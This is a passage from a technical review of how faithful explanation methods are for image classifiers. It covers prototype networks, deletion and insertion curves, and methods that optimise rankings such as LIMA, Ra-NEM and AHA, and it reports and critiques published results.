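This enlargement, like Grad-CAM's, assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that in most of the CNNs used for this purpose, the average receptive field covers the whole image. The smallest average they found, for VGG-19, was about 70% of the image. They also point out that swapping the rows and columns of the grid would break the link between cells and pixels. Because step 4 ignores position, the swap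 would leave every class score unchanged but move the boxes to the wrong places.

The box may mark the right pixels even when the receptive field is wide, because pixels near the field's centre usually have the most influence. Confirming that it does requires measurement.

### Deleting the marked pixels

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, compared three ways of locating a match:

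- Upsampling is the enlargement described above.
- SmoothGrad, applied to the similarity, uses ten noisy copies of the image and multiplies the result by the input.
- Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), from *This looks more like that* (2021), takes the similarity to one prototype and passes it back to the pixels by the rules of LRP.

They masked the top-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image and recorded what fraction of the starting similarity remained at the cell that had originally matched. They stopped at 2% to avoid making the images too unlike the training data. They ran the tests on CUB-200 and Stanford Cars, which has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. They also tested ProtoTree, which uses prototypes in a decision tree instead of a weighted sum.

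These are the areas under the deletion curves, multiplied by 10,000. Lower is better, and 200 means the similarity did not fall. The first number in each cell is for the training patches that define the prototypes, and the second is for matching patches in test images.

| Network and images | Upsampling | SmoothGrad × input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 74 / 136 | 77 / 139 |
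| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 74 / 132 | 62 / 121 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 91 / 176 | 68 / 141 | 61 / 136 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 196 / 190 | 181 / 164 | 153 / 130 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 192 / 181 | 175 / 168 | 150 / 142 |

Dividing by 200 gives the average share of the similarity that remained. For ProtoPNet on test photographs of cars, this share was 88% with upsampling and 68% with PRP. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, it was 98% with upsampling, so the pixels that upsampling marked had almost no effect on the match. The differences are smallest on the cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even a misplaced box overlaps it.

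Upsampling came last in every row, but the test did not include a random order for comparison. Some of the gap may come from the shape of the removed regions, since upsampling removes one compact area and the other methods can remove pixels that are more scattered. Xu-Darme and colleagues reduced this effect by slightly blurring the SmoothGrad and PRP maps.

They left out guided backpropagation because of the 2018 randomisation tests. PRP may have a similar weakness, because Sixt and colleagues found that common variants of LRP ignore a network's later layers. The deletion test doesn't check for this weakness.

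When the test was extended to 10% of the image, removing less than 2% in PRP's order cut the average similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes on ResNet-50 to below a fifth of its original value. The same drop required removing about 7% for ProtoTree and the VGG-19 version. Most of the similarity thus seems to depend on a small area, even though the receptive field is much larger.

A misplaced box can make a network look biased. When upsampling placed the boxes, 51.9% of ProtoTree's matching patches in test photographs lay almost entirely on the background, compared with 0.5% when PRP placed them. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite the work that introduced PRP as evidence that ProtoPNet's imprecise maps can also hide a real bias, such as reliance on a watermark.

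*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adopted PRP partly because of these results. It notes that two later designs, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, use the same simple enlargement as ProtoPNet.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

If the box contained everything that mattered, changing the rest of the photograph would not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested this with an adversarial attack in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). They drew the box around the top 10% of the enlarged map and searched for the change outside it that most reduced the similarity to the best-matching prototype.

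They also tried a repair. During training, the network processes each image a second time with everything outside the marked region masked, and a penalty applies if the similarity map changes. In addition, half of the training images have random rectangles altered with grey or noise. The table gives the average fall in similarity on CUB-200 before and after the best version of the repair, which for TesNet used only the random rectangles:

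| Network (ResNet-34) | Fall before | Fall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

The attack searches for the most damaging change, so ordinary variation in the background would probably change the similarity by less than 23.7%. The percentages are also hard to compare between networks with different similarity formulas. ProtoPNet's logarithm is steep near a perfect match, so doubling d² from 0.01 to 0.02, with ε = 0.0001, lowers the similarity by 15%. TesNet instead projects each cell onto the prototype, which Sacha and colleagues think is the main reason for TesNet's low percentage.

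The repair makes the box more accurate by changing the network, so it can't help explain a network already in use. Its penalty is also close to what the benchmark measures. Still, the network lost no accuracy when the figure fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, although computing the penalty made training take about 40% longer.

### Limiting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues propose PixPNet, which takes its features from earlier layers, whose receptive fields are smaller. Its heat map gives each pixel the highest similarity of any cell whose receptive field contains that pixel.

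They tested the maps by starting from a random image and restoring the original pixels in the map's order until the similarity to the prototype had recovered. These are the shares of pixels needed on CUB-200, where lower is better:

| CNN | Average receptive field | Accuracy | PixPNet's map | Upsampling | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cut early | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% | not tested |
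| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% | not tested |
| ResNet-18, cut early | 15.4% | 57.2% | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, cut early | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

PixPNet's map scored better than upsampling in every comparison. PRP came last on ResNet-50, although it had the best deletion scores on that architecture in tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues. The tests used different networks, and insertion tends to give smooth maps better scores, so it is unclear whether PRP is generally better than upsampling.

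Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only network of its kind that truly locates object parts. This claim is fair for the versions with small receptive fields. But the most accurate version, at 81.8%, has a receptive field that covers 100% of the image on average, so the guarantee that nothing outside the marked area affected the match is trivial for that version. A version with an average receptive field of 9.7% of the image reached 75.3% accuracy.

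### Similar to the network, different to people

Even a correctly placed box doesn't explain why the network found two patches similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed with two experiments that the reason can be something people don't see.

In the first, they added noise to photographs to make a prototype match a different, chosen place, such as a bird's stomach instead of its head. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one of the five matched the chosen place in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

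Training the networks on adversarially altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment is more worrying for ordinary use because it does not rely on specially designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to all the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species, which might happen by accident if the images came from different sources. With ResNet-34, overall accuracy was 82.1% when the test images of those species were also compressed, but 46.1% when they were not. The images of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by roughly 70 percentage points.

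The network had learned to treat traces of compression as evidence for a species. Its explanations still showed pairs of matching bird parts, without indicating that compression had contributed to the match. The similarity scores were correct, but a user would have misunderstood what they measured.

Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, largely removed the difference in accuracy between compressed test images (76.6%) and the originals (77.7%). The similarities became more stable, but Hoffmann and colleagues say the problem did not disappear completely.

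To find out what a match depends on, researchers can change one property of the image, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still responds. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of open problems with these networks, describes this method as more faithful than having a vision-language model describe the match in words. The description reflects what the vision-language model recognises in the patch, which may not be what the classifier used.

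### How many prototypes the decision needs

ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for 200 species, but an explanation usually shows only about ten. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether the prototypes shown are enough to guarantee the label.

They illustrate the problem with two species of penguin. In one photograph, the best-matching prototype is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, and the network gives "royal penguin" a score of 115 and "emperor penguin" 47. The same prototype is the best match in a second photograph, again with a similarity of 8, but two emperor penguin prototypes have similarities of 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, which raises the score for "emperor penguin" to 137. An explanation that shows only the beak is identical for both photographs, although the network labels them differently.

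One method for finding how many prototypes are needed to guarantee a label adds them to a list, from most to least similar. It stops when no combination of similarities for the remaining prototypes could change the label, given that each must lie between zero and the lowest similarity on the list. On average, this took 239 prototypes on CUB-200, 25 on Stanford Cars and 9 on MNIST.

This standard is much stricter than sufficiency measured by masking. Some combinations the method has to rule out may never occur in a real photograph, so a shorter list could be reliable in practice. But a user who sees ten matches can't conclude that those ten were enough to determine the label.

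The number of prototypes needed depends heavily on the network's design. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other prototype networks in *Beyond L2*. On CUB-200, the average number needed was 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 95 for a version with Gaussian prototypes, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's accuracy was 82.7%, close to ProtoPNet's 83.9%. *Beyond L2* attributes PIP-Net's short lists to class weights that are never negative and mostly zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class. These counts measure only the length of the explanation, so the boxes can be in the wrong places even when the list is short.

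*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tackles the location problem in a vision transformer rather than a CNN. It divides the object into parts and compares each part, and each pair of parts, with learned prototypes. Every comparison uses only the patches of the parts involved, and the class score is the exact sum of the comparisons. For part k and class c, the contribution is

s · wₖ · (cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1)

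where fₖ describes the part, Pₖ is the class's prototype for it, wₖ is the part's share of the object's area and s is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes 0 and anything else lowers the score. The explanation reports how much each comparison adds to the predicted class's lead over the average of the next three classes, so evidence that favours all four equally cancels out. The guarantee holds only for a given division into parts. Masking one part could change the area assigned to the object, and with it the weights of all the others.

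## Rankings found by optimising the curves themselves

BagNet and ProtoPNet change the classifier so that its score comes with an explanation. Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and searches for the ranking that does best on the deletion and insertion curves. If researchers accept those curves as the measure of a good ranking, it makes sense to optimise them directly, but a high score may then show only that the search worked.

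### How many orders there are, and when one of them is best

As before, u(S) is the class score when only the patches in S are visible. The insertion area of an order is roughly the average of u over the first patch, the first two, the first three and so on. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 patches and about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders. An exact search doesn't have to try them all, because u depends only on which patches are visible, not on the order in which they appeared. The best total on the way to a set S is u(S) plus the highest of the best totals for the sets made by removing one patch from S, so each set needs only one run of the network. At 1,000 images per second, the 2⁴⁹ sets of a 7 × 7 grid would take about 18,000 years, and the 2¹⁶ sets of a 4 × 4 grid would take about a minute.

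The order with the largest area may not be best at every size. An order that is best at every size exists only under a condition that *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* calls monotonicity, which requires the best set of k patches to lie inside the best set of k + 1 for every k. One order then passes through all the best sets and reaches the highest possible score at every size. Otherwise, an order that is best at some sizes must score below the maximum at others.

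Here are two made-up scores for an image with three patches, where b and c count only together:

| Score | Order | 1 patch visible | 2 patches | 3 patches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 8bc | Best set of each size | 3 | 8 | 11 | 7.33 |
| | a, b, c | 3 | 3 | 11 | 5.67 |
| | b, c, a | 0 | 8 | 11 | 6.33 |
| max(5a, 6bc) | Best set of each size | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 |
| | a, b, c | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 |
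| | b, c, a | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.00 |

In both cases the best single patch is a, but the best pair is b and c, so no order reaches the average in the "best set" rows. The condition for deletion fails when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example with two strips of grass, c is the most damaging single patch to remove, but a and b are the most damaging pair.

The condition always holds if the score is a sum over patches, as in MedicalPatchNet. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* concedes that the condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but points out that anyone who publishes a single heat map assumes it, since otherwise every size would need its own map. This is a fair objection to heat maps in general, and better optimisation doesn't remove it.

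### Greedy search and the meaningless five per cent

Since an exact search is infeasible, most methods are greedy. A forward search starts with nothing visible and at each step adds the patch that raises the score most. A backward search starts with the full image and at each step removes the patch that lowers the score least. For n patches, either search needs at most n(n + 1)/2 runs of the classifier, or 1,225 for 49 patches.

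Neither the forward nor the backward search is reliable. In the table above, the forward search finds the ranking a, b, c for both scores, and the backward search finds b, c, a for both. The backward search does better on the first score because it keeps b and c together as long as possible, but worse on the second because a seems unnecessary while b and c are both present.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, applied the backward search to single pixels. Their method, sufficient input subsets, masks pixels one at a time until none are left, then restores them in reverse order until the class probability passes a chosen threshold. The restored pixels form a small set that is enough for a confident prediction. A full backward search takes 524,800 runs of the classifier for a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 image and would take more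 than a billion for an ImageNet image, so for ImageNet they used gradients to choose batches of pixels to remove.

CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident with 95% of the image masked, even though people could not make out anything meaningful in the remaining 50 or so pixels. On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for a confident prediction often lay near the border of the picture, away from the object.

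Carter and colleagues blame the networks and the datasets. The remaining pixels are unaltered, unlike those in an adversarial image, and new networks trained only on such subsets of pixels reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real regularities of the benchmark, though not ones that people would accept as evidence.

The retraining result is weakened because the positions of the kept pixels can reveal the label. Those pixels were selected using a trained network to support a particular class, and Rong and colleagues found this kind of leak with other masks on the same dataset.

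The search can also choose among an enormous number of nearly blank images, none of which resembles the training data, and it needs only one that the network labels confidently. Finding one exposes a fault in the network, which should have low confidence when given only 50 scattered pixels, but it doesn't show that the network relied on those pixels when it classified the whole photograph. Carter and colleagues also found that randomly masking inputs during training reduced the problem, which fits the idea that unfamiliarity with masked images is part of the cause.

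The result suggests that optimising the curves is risky, because a ranking with an excellent insertion area may start with a few dozen specks. *Learn to Rank* also warns that optimising single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts and target weaknesses of the particular architecture. Most of the methods below search over larger regions or train on them.

### Choosing regions by their added value

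In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat explanation as the problem of choosing the best k regions out of m. To form the regions, they rank the patches of a grid using a saliency map from an existing method, then group patches that are adjacent in the ranking. For bird images, the grid has 10 × 10 patches and each region contains four, so the first region consists of the four highest-ranked patches, wherever they are in the picture.

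A forward greedy search then adds the region that gives the largest sum of four terms:

- Consistency is the similarity between the network's features for the chosen regions alone and the features that stand for the class.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for the image *without* the chosen regions.
- Effectiveness adds up each chosen region's distance to its nearest neighbour among the chosen regions, in terms of the network's features, and so favours variety.
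- Confidence comes from a second network trained to estimate its own uncertainty, and favours selections that look like familiar images.

The first two terms are closely related to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so the search optimises something very similar to both curves without calculating their areas.

On the bird photographs of CUB-200, the consistency term alone gave an insertion area of 0.6905 and a deletion area of 0.1019. The collaboration term alone gave a much worse insertion area, 0.5409, but a better deletion area, 0.0771. Each term favoured its own curve, as one would expect if the curves measure different things. Together, the two terms gave 0.7181 and 0.0641, better on both curves than either term alone. The two curves can conflict in principle, but on these photographs a greedy search was still far enough from the best order that adding a second objective improved both.

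### A guarantee that its own authors no longer use

The 2024 method came with a mathematical guarantee. If F is the sum of the four terms, Sₖ the greedy choice of k regions and S*ₖ the best possible choice, then

F(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(S*ₖ) ≈ 0.63 · F(S*ₖ)

This is a classical theorem from 1978, and it has two conditions. First, adding a region must never lower F. Second, F must be submodular, meaning that a region adds less (or at least no more) when more regions are already there:

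F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B), whenever A is part of B

Redundant evidence has this property because the second strip of grass adds less than the first, but complementary evidence does not have it. In the score 3a + 8bc, patch c adds nothing to an empty image but adds 8 points once b is visible.

Chen and colleagues prove both conditions for their objective, but only by assuming that every region is very small and that every added region helps. With 25 regions, each covers 4% of the image. For three of the four terms, they show only that the two sides of the inequality are approximately equal, not which side is larger.

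The effectiveness term can also violate the first condition. Suppose two chosen regions are at a distance of 1 from each other, so the term is 1 + 1 = 2. If we add an exact copy of one region, that region and its copy each have a nearest distance of 0, while the other region's nearest distance stays at 1, so the term falls from 2 to 1.

The group has since dropped the claim. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) present a faster successor, LIMA, in a second paper with the short title *Less is More*. The revised version of that paper assumes neither condition and justifies the greedy search only by its results. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use the same kind of search and also say they don't rely on a formal guarantee. Even a valid guarantee would have applied to the four-term sum, not to the area under either curve.

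### What the search gained on CNNs

The 2024 method improved every map it started from. Its best starting point was HSIC, the masking method from *Making Sense of Dependence*, which measures how strongly the network's output depends on whether each grid cell is visible.

| Images | HSIC, deletion | With region search | HSIC, insertion | With region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.0647 | 0.0613 | 0.6843 | 0.7262 |
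| Faces (Celeb-A) | 0.1151 | 0.1054 | 0.5692 | 0.5752 |
| Faces (VGG-Face2) | 0.1317 | 0.1304 | 0.6694 | 0.6705 |

The gains on faces were small, but they were larger when the search started from a weaker map. On Celeb-A, the search reduced Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.2865 to 0.1549.

The search did much worse without a map to start from. On the birds, the insertion area fell from 0.6903 with a plain 7 × 7 grid to 0.6159 with a 10 × 10 grid and 0.5805 with a 14 × 14 grid. The best order on a finer grid should be hardly any worse, because each patch of the 7 × 7 grid splits into four patches of the 14 × 14 grid, and ranking those four one after another would nearly reproduce the coarse curve. The decline must come from the search, either because the greedy steps went wrong more often or because the four-term objective stopped tracking the insertion area. All three grids also had worse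 deletion areas than HSIC, which doesn't use a search.

LIMA replaces the prior map with superpixels, 49 by default, and builds the ranking from both ends. At each step it puts the most valuable region at the front. It then takes the eight candidates that looked least valuable and puts the worst of them at the back. This reduces the number of candidate sets to score from 1,225 to 805.

Chen and colleagues tested LIMA on a ResNet-101 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly:

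| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.1148 | 0.2613 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0521 | 0.1482 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.1101 | 0.4920 | 0.84 |
| HSIC | 0.0866 | 0.4448 | 0.90 |
| Region search of 2024 | 0.0643 | 0.5063 | not given |
| LIMA | 0.0567 | 0.6538 | 5.01 |

LIMA has a large lead on insertion, partly because of the test conditions. The insertion test starts from a black image rather than a blurred one, and LIMA also blacks out hidden regions during its search. RISE had only 500 masks, while LIMA could run the network up to 1,660 times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for RISE on ResNet50. Integrated gradients did slightly better than LIMA on deletion but came last on insertion.

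Building the ranking from both ends makes LIMA faster but lowers the insertion area. On ImageBind, a transformer, this version took 20 seconds and reached an insertion area of 0.7463, while a full forward search took 32 seconds and reached 0.8099.

### Searching for the right answer in a misclassified photograph

Both papers also apply the search to photographs that the network misclassified, looking for regions that raise the probability of the true class. For a ResNet-101 and 400 misclassified photographs of birds, the highest probability of the true class at any point averaged 0.249 with HSIC's ranking, 0.451 with the 2024 search and 0.600 with LIMA. LIMA's average rose to 0.792 with regions from Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects.

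In 2024, Chen and colleagues described the darkened regions as the cause of the error. The revised LIMA paper calls the result counterfactual evidence about the model rather than an identified cause. This is more accurate because, although it is useful to know that the network would have been right without certain regions, many different selections might have had the same effect.

The measure also increases when the search has more options. It takes the maximum over all points of the curve, and it rose steadily as the grid became finer, from 0.451 with 5 × 5 patches to 0.547 with 12 × 12, while the insertion area fell from 0.171 to 0.125. A search with enough small patches to choose from may produce a high probability for almost any class. Searching for regions that support a third, arbitrarily chosen species would show how much of the 0.792 is due to the bird.

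### Ra-NEM: a network trained to produce the ranking

Searching for a ranking separately for each image is slow, so Ra-NEM, the method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trains a second network, the explainer, to produce the ranking in one step. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the explainer takes its internal feature maps and returns a value for every pixel.

The area under the insertion curve is an average over all numbers of visible pixels, so a random sample of those numbers gives an unbiased estimate of it. During training, Ra-NEM therefore draws a random k, keeps the k pixels that the explainer values most, and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. The loss is

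loss = −p(class | top k pixels kept, the rest replaced)

where the class is the one that the classifier predicts for the full photograph. Six values of k per photograph, spread over the whole range, worked better than one. On ResNet50, the score described below rose from 0.520 with one value to 0.607 with six.

Choosing the top k pixels makes training difficult because a small change in a pixel's value usually doesn't change which pixels are chosen. The gradient is then zero, so the explainer learns nothing. Ra-NEM deals with this in two steps.

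It first adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every value and picks the top k of the noisy values. A Gumbel number is −log(−log U), with U drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Gumbel noise makes this equivalent to drawing k pixels without replacement, where the probability of drawing pixel i next is proportional to e^aᵢ and aᵢ is the pixel's value. If three pixels have the values 2, 1 and 0, they are drawn first with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Pixels just below the cut-off are sometimes included, so the explainer can test whether including them helps.

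The classifier then receives a hard mask of zeros and ones, but the backward pass computes gradients as if the mask were a smooth S-shaped function of each value's distance from the cut-off. Pixels near the cut-off receive the strongest correction.

After training on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM needs about 4 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE. The main measure is the insertion area minus the deletion area, which the paper calls faithfulness. Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 and RISE 0.422. The averages conceal large differences:

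| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Information bottleneck (IBA) | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

IBA adds noise to the network's internal signals to find how much of them is unnecessary for the prediction. On the three CNNs alone, Ra-NEM averages 0.490, IBA 0.455 and RISE 0.451.

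Most of Ra-NEM's lead over RISE comes from the transformer and from ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that borrows design features from transformers. On ResNet50, its advantage over RISE is the only one that the paper doesn't mark as highly significant. Five further training runs on that network scored between 0.581 and 0.602, below the published 0.607.

On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.137 behind RISE, which needs no training. Better rankings evidently exist for those photographs than the ones Ra-NEM's trained network found. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* suggests that the network missed them because it only predicts a ranking and never tests it on the photograph being explained. The score of a method that optimises the curve is therefore not an upper limit on what the curve allows.

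### Two details in the Ra-NEM paper

The paper's formula for the deletion curve is unusual. It removes the *least* important pixels first, keeping the n − i most important after i steps, and uses 1 minus the class probability instead of the probability itself. With a single filler, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves then always add up to 1, and the paper concludes that a method that optimises insertion also optimises deletion.

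That follows from the formula but not from the ordinary deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first. If the score is 3a + 8bc and the order is b, c, a, the ordinary test removes b first, while the formula removes a first. The published scores use Muzellec and colleagues' version of the test, so they are presumably based on the ordinary curve.

Ra-NEM's loss rewards rankings whose top pixels preserve the class, but not rankings where removing those pixels destroys it. Ra-NEM is therefore optimised for only one of the two curves, and its performance on the other is closer to an independent test than the paper suggests.

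The other detail is in a table that compares Ra-NEM with gradient methods, with and without FORGrad's filter against high frequencies. The caption refers to ResNet50, and Ra-NEM's 0.607 is the ResNet50 result. But the unfiltered scores for the gradient methods, such as 0.294 for plain gradients and 0.374 for integrated gradients, match their averages over all four networks. In the supplement, the ResNet50 scores for these two methods are 0.396 and 0.397. Ra-NEM is still well ahead, but the table exaggerates its lead over plain gradients by about half.

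### AHA: sorting that a network can learn from

*Learn to Rank* trains its explainer, AHA, on both curves in their ordinary form. It makes the sorting gradual instead of drawing a selection at random and smoothing the cut-off.

AHA first averages the map's values over the cells of a grid. It compares each cell's value aᵢ with evenly spaced target values pⱼ, one for each place in the ranking:

Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

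It adds Gumbel noise to these numbers, divides them by a temperature τ and exponentiates the results. It then rescales the table's rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1 (Sinkhorn normalisation). Each entry is now the degree to which cell i occupies place j.

Take two cells with the values 0.9 and 0.4, the target values 1 and 0.5, a temperature of 0.1 and no noise. The rescaled table is:

| | First place | Second place |
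|---|---|---|
| Cell with 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Cell with 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

AHA "deletes the top cell" by replacing 92% of the first cell and 8% of the second. If the first cell's value rises a little, its share also rises and the class probability changes smoothly, so the explainer can learn from gradients. The explainer's loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area, each estimated from 16 steps.

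To keep AHA from finding meaningless specks, the grid varies at random between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28 cells and shifts position, and a penalty discourages isolated peaks. Once trained, the explainer produces a value for every pixel. It can also refine its map for a particular photograph with a few more training steps on that photograph alone.

The main results are for vision transformers. The one CNN is a ConvNeXt, tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with the results averaged over black, grey and blurred fillers:

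| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.316 | 0.601 | 0.019 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.004 |
| AHA | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.005 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.158 | 0.608 | 0.313 |

AHA is far ahead on deletion but behind Grad-CAM on insertion, even after refinement. AHA was trained to optimise both, whereas Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from a single backward pass. AHA's loss counts the two equally, so a larger gain in deletion can make up for a drop in insertion. Smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's also tend to score better on insertion.

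### An explainer that doesn't look at the network

AHA's explainer receives the photograph and the name of the class, but nothing from the classifier. The classifier influences the map only during training, unless the user adds refinement steps. Randomising the classifier's weights after training would therefore leave AHA's unrefined map unchanged, so it would fail the parameter randomisation test as completely as BagNet's map of VGG-16 does.

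*Learn to Rank* retrained a transformer classifier on images in which every photograph of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. AHA's explainer, trained on the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of the class but not the circle. Up to five refinement steps, which use the altered classifier, gradually moved the map towards the circle. Retraining the explainer would presumably have helped too, but the user would need to know that the classifier had changed.

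The explainer also transfers well between classifiers, which the paper counts as an advantage. On correctly classified photographs, an explainer trained for one vision transformer lost only 9% of its score when applied to a second, and one trained for the second lost 6% on the first. Much of what the explainer learns about a class therefore seems to hold for any good classifier. The sharp object outlines in its maps may come from DINOv3, the large general-purpose vision model it is built on, rather than from the classifier being explained, since DINOv3 already encodes where objects end.

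Ra-NEM uses the classifier's feature maps, so its explanations change when the weights do. The rank correlation between its maps before and after the weights are randomised is low on all four classifiers, at 0.091 on ResNet50, −0.096 on ConvNeXt, 0.182 on VGG16 and 0.029 on the transformer. The average of 0.051 overstates how clearly Ra-NEM passes this test, because the positive and negative correlations partly cancel.

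A trained explainer also passes this test more easily than other methods do. Ra-NEM's explainer was trained on the feature maps of one particular classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights produces feature maps unlike any it was trained on, so its output would probably change a great deal even if it had learned very little about which pixels matter.

### Whether an optimised score is still evidence

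A curve's measurements are still valid when the ranking was optimised for that curve. If the class probability stays high when only the top-ranked 10% of pixels are shown on a black background, the network really does respond that way to that image. Someone who wants to know which small part of a photograph is enough for the label, with a given filler, should prefer the method that finds the smallest part.

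If a method based on some other principle does well on the curves, that is a reason to expect it to do well on related tests. A method trained on the curves would do well on them anyway, so we can only tell whether its rankings are good in other respects by using measures that were not part of its training.

In the cleanest check of this kind, reported in Ra-NEM's supplement, training with only noise as the filler gave a score of 0.465 on ConvNeXt, and training with all three fillers gave 0.468. The test used black for deletion and blur for insertion. Ra-NEM's advantage on that network therefore doesn't depend on training with the fillers used in the test. Covert and colleagues, by contrast, measured a large effect of matching fillers for RISE's method.

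Results on other measures are more mixed. One measure is the share of pixels a tester must remove to change the predicted class. Another is μFidelity, the correlation between the importance of random groups of pixels and the drop in the score when those groups are removed. Unlike the curves, μFidelity uses the map's values, not just their order.

| Measure not used as the objective | Classifier | Optimised ranking | Best of the others compared |
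|---|---|---|---|
| Share removed before the class changes (low is good) | ResNet50 | Ra-NEM 0.168 | RISE 0.242 |
| | ConvNeXt | Ra-NEM 0.212 | RISE 0.438 |
| μFidelity (high is good) | ResNet-101, ImageNet | LIMA 0.420 | HSIC 0.581 |
| | CLIP with a ResNet-101, ImageNet | LIMA 0.383 | HSIC 0.437 |
| | Bird classifier, CUB-200 | LIMA 0.355 | HSIC 0.344 |
| | Face recognition, Celeb-A | LIMA 0.574 | HSIC 0.553 |
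| | Face recognition, VGG-Face2 | LIMA 0.536 | HSIC 0.530 |

Ra-NEM's results in the first two rows are encouraging because it was not trained to destroy the class prediction. But the paper compares it with only two other methods on this measure, and blacking out scattered pixels can quickly disrupt a CNN regardless of how important those pixels are.

On the two ImageNet networks in the table, LIMA had by far the best insertion area but a lower μFidelity than HSIC, and on the plain ResNet-101 it was even behind plain gradients, at 0.456. Chen and colleagues correctly point out that μFidelity assumes the effects of pixels add up, but the same assumption applies to HSIC and plain gradients, which still did better.

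Part of the problem may be how LIMA turns its ranking into numbers. The first region gets a fixed value. Each later region gets the previous region's value minus the size of the change it causes in the sum of consistency and collaboration. Suppose the fixed value is 1, and the sum is 0.1 after the first region, 0.9 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The regions then get 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The second region caused nearly all of the increase, but it is rated far below the first and the same as the third, which caused none. A greedy search usually puts the most influential region first, so this extreme case should be uncommon, but it will occur when two regions matter only together.

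Finer optimisation may also improve the target measure while worsening others. On ImageBind, a transformer, increasing the number of regions from 49 to 100 improved LIMA's deletion area from 0.128 to 0.120 but lowered μFidelity from 0.355 to 0.329. But a more thorough search over the original 49 regions improved both measures.

AHA did well on one such measure on ConvNeXt. *Learn to Rank* masks each photograph in proportion to the map's values, so the pixels with the lowest values fade most. The class probability then fell by 24% on average with AHA's unrefined map and by 42% with Grad-CAM's. But a map that is bright everywhere would cause no fall, so this measure doesn't penalise a map for marking too much.

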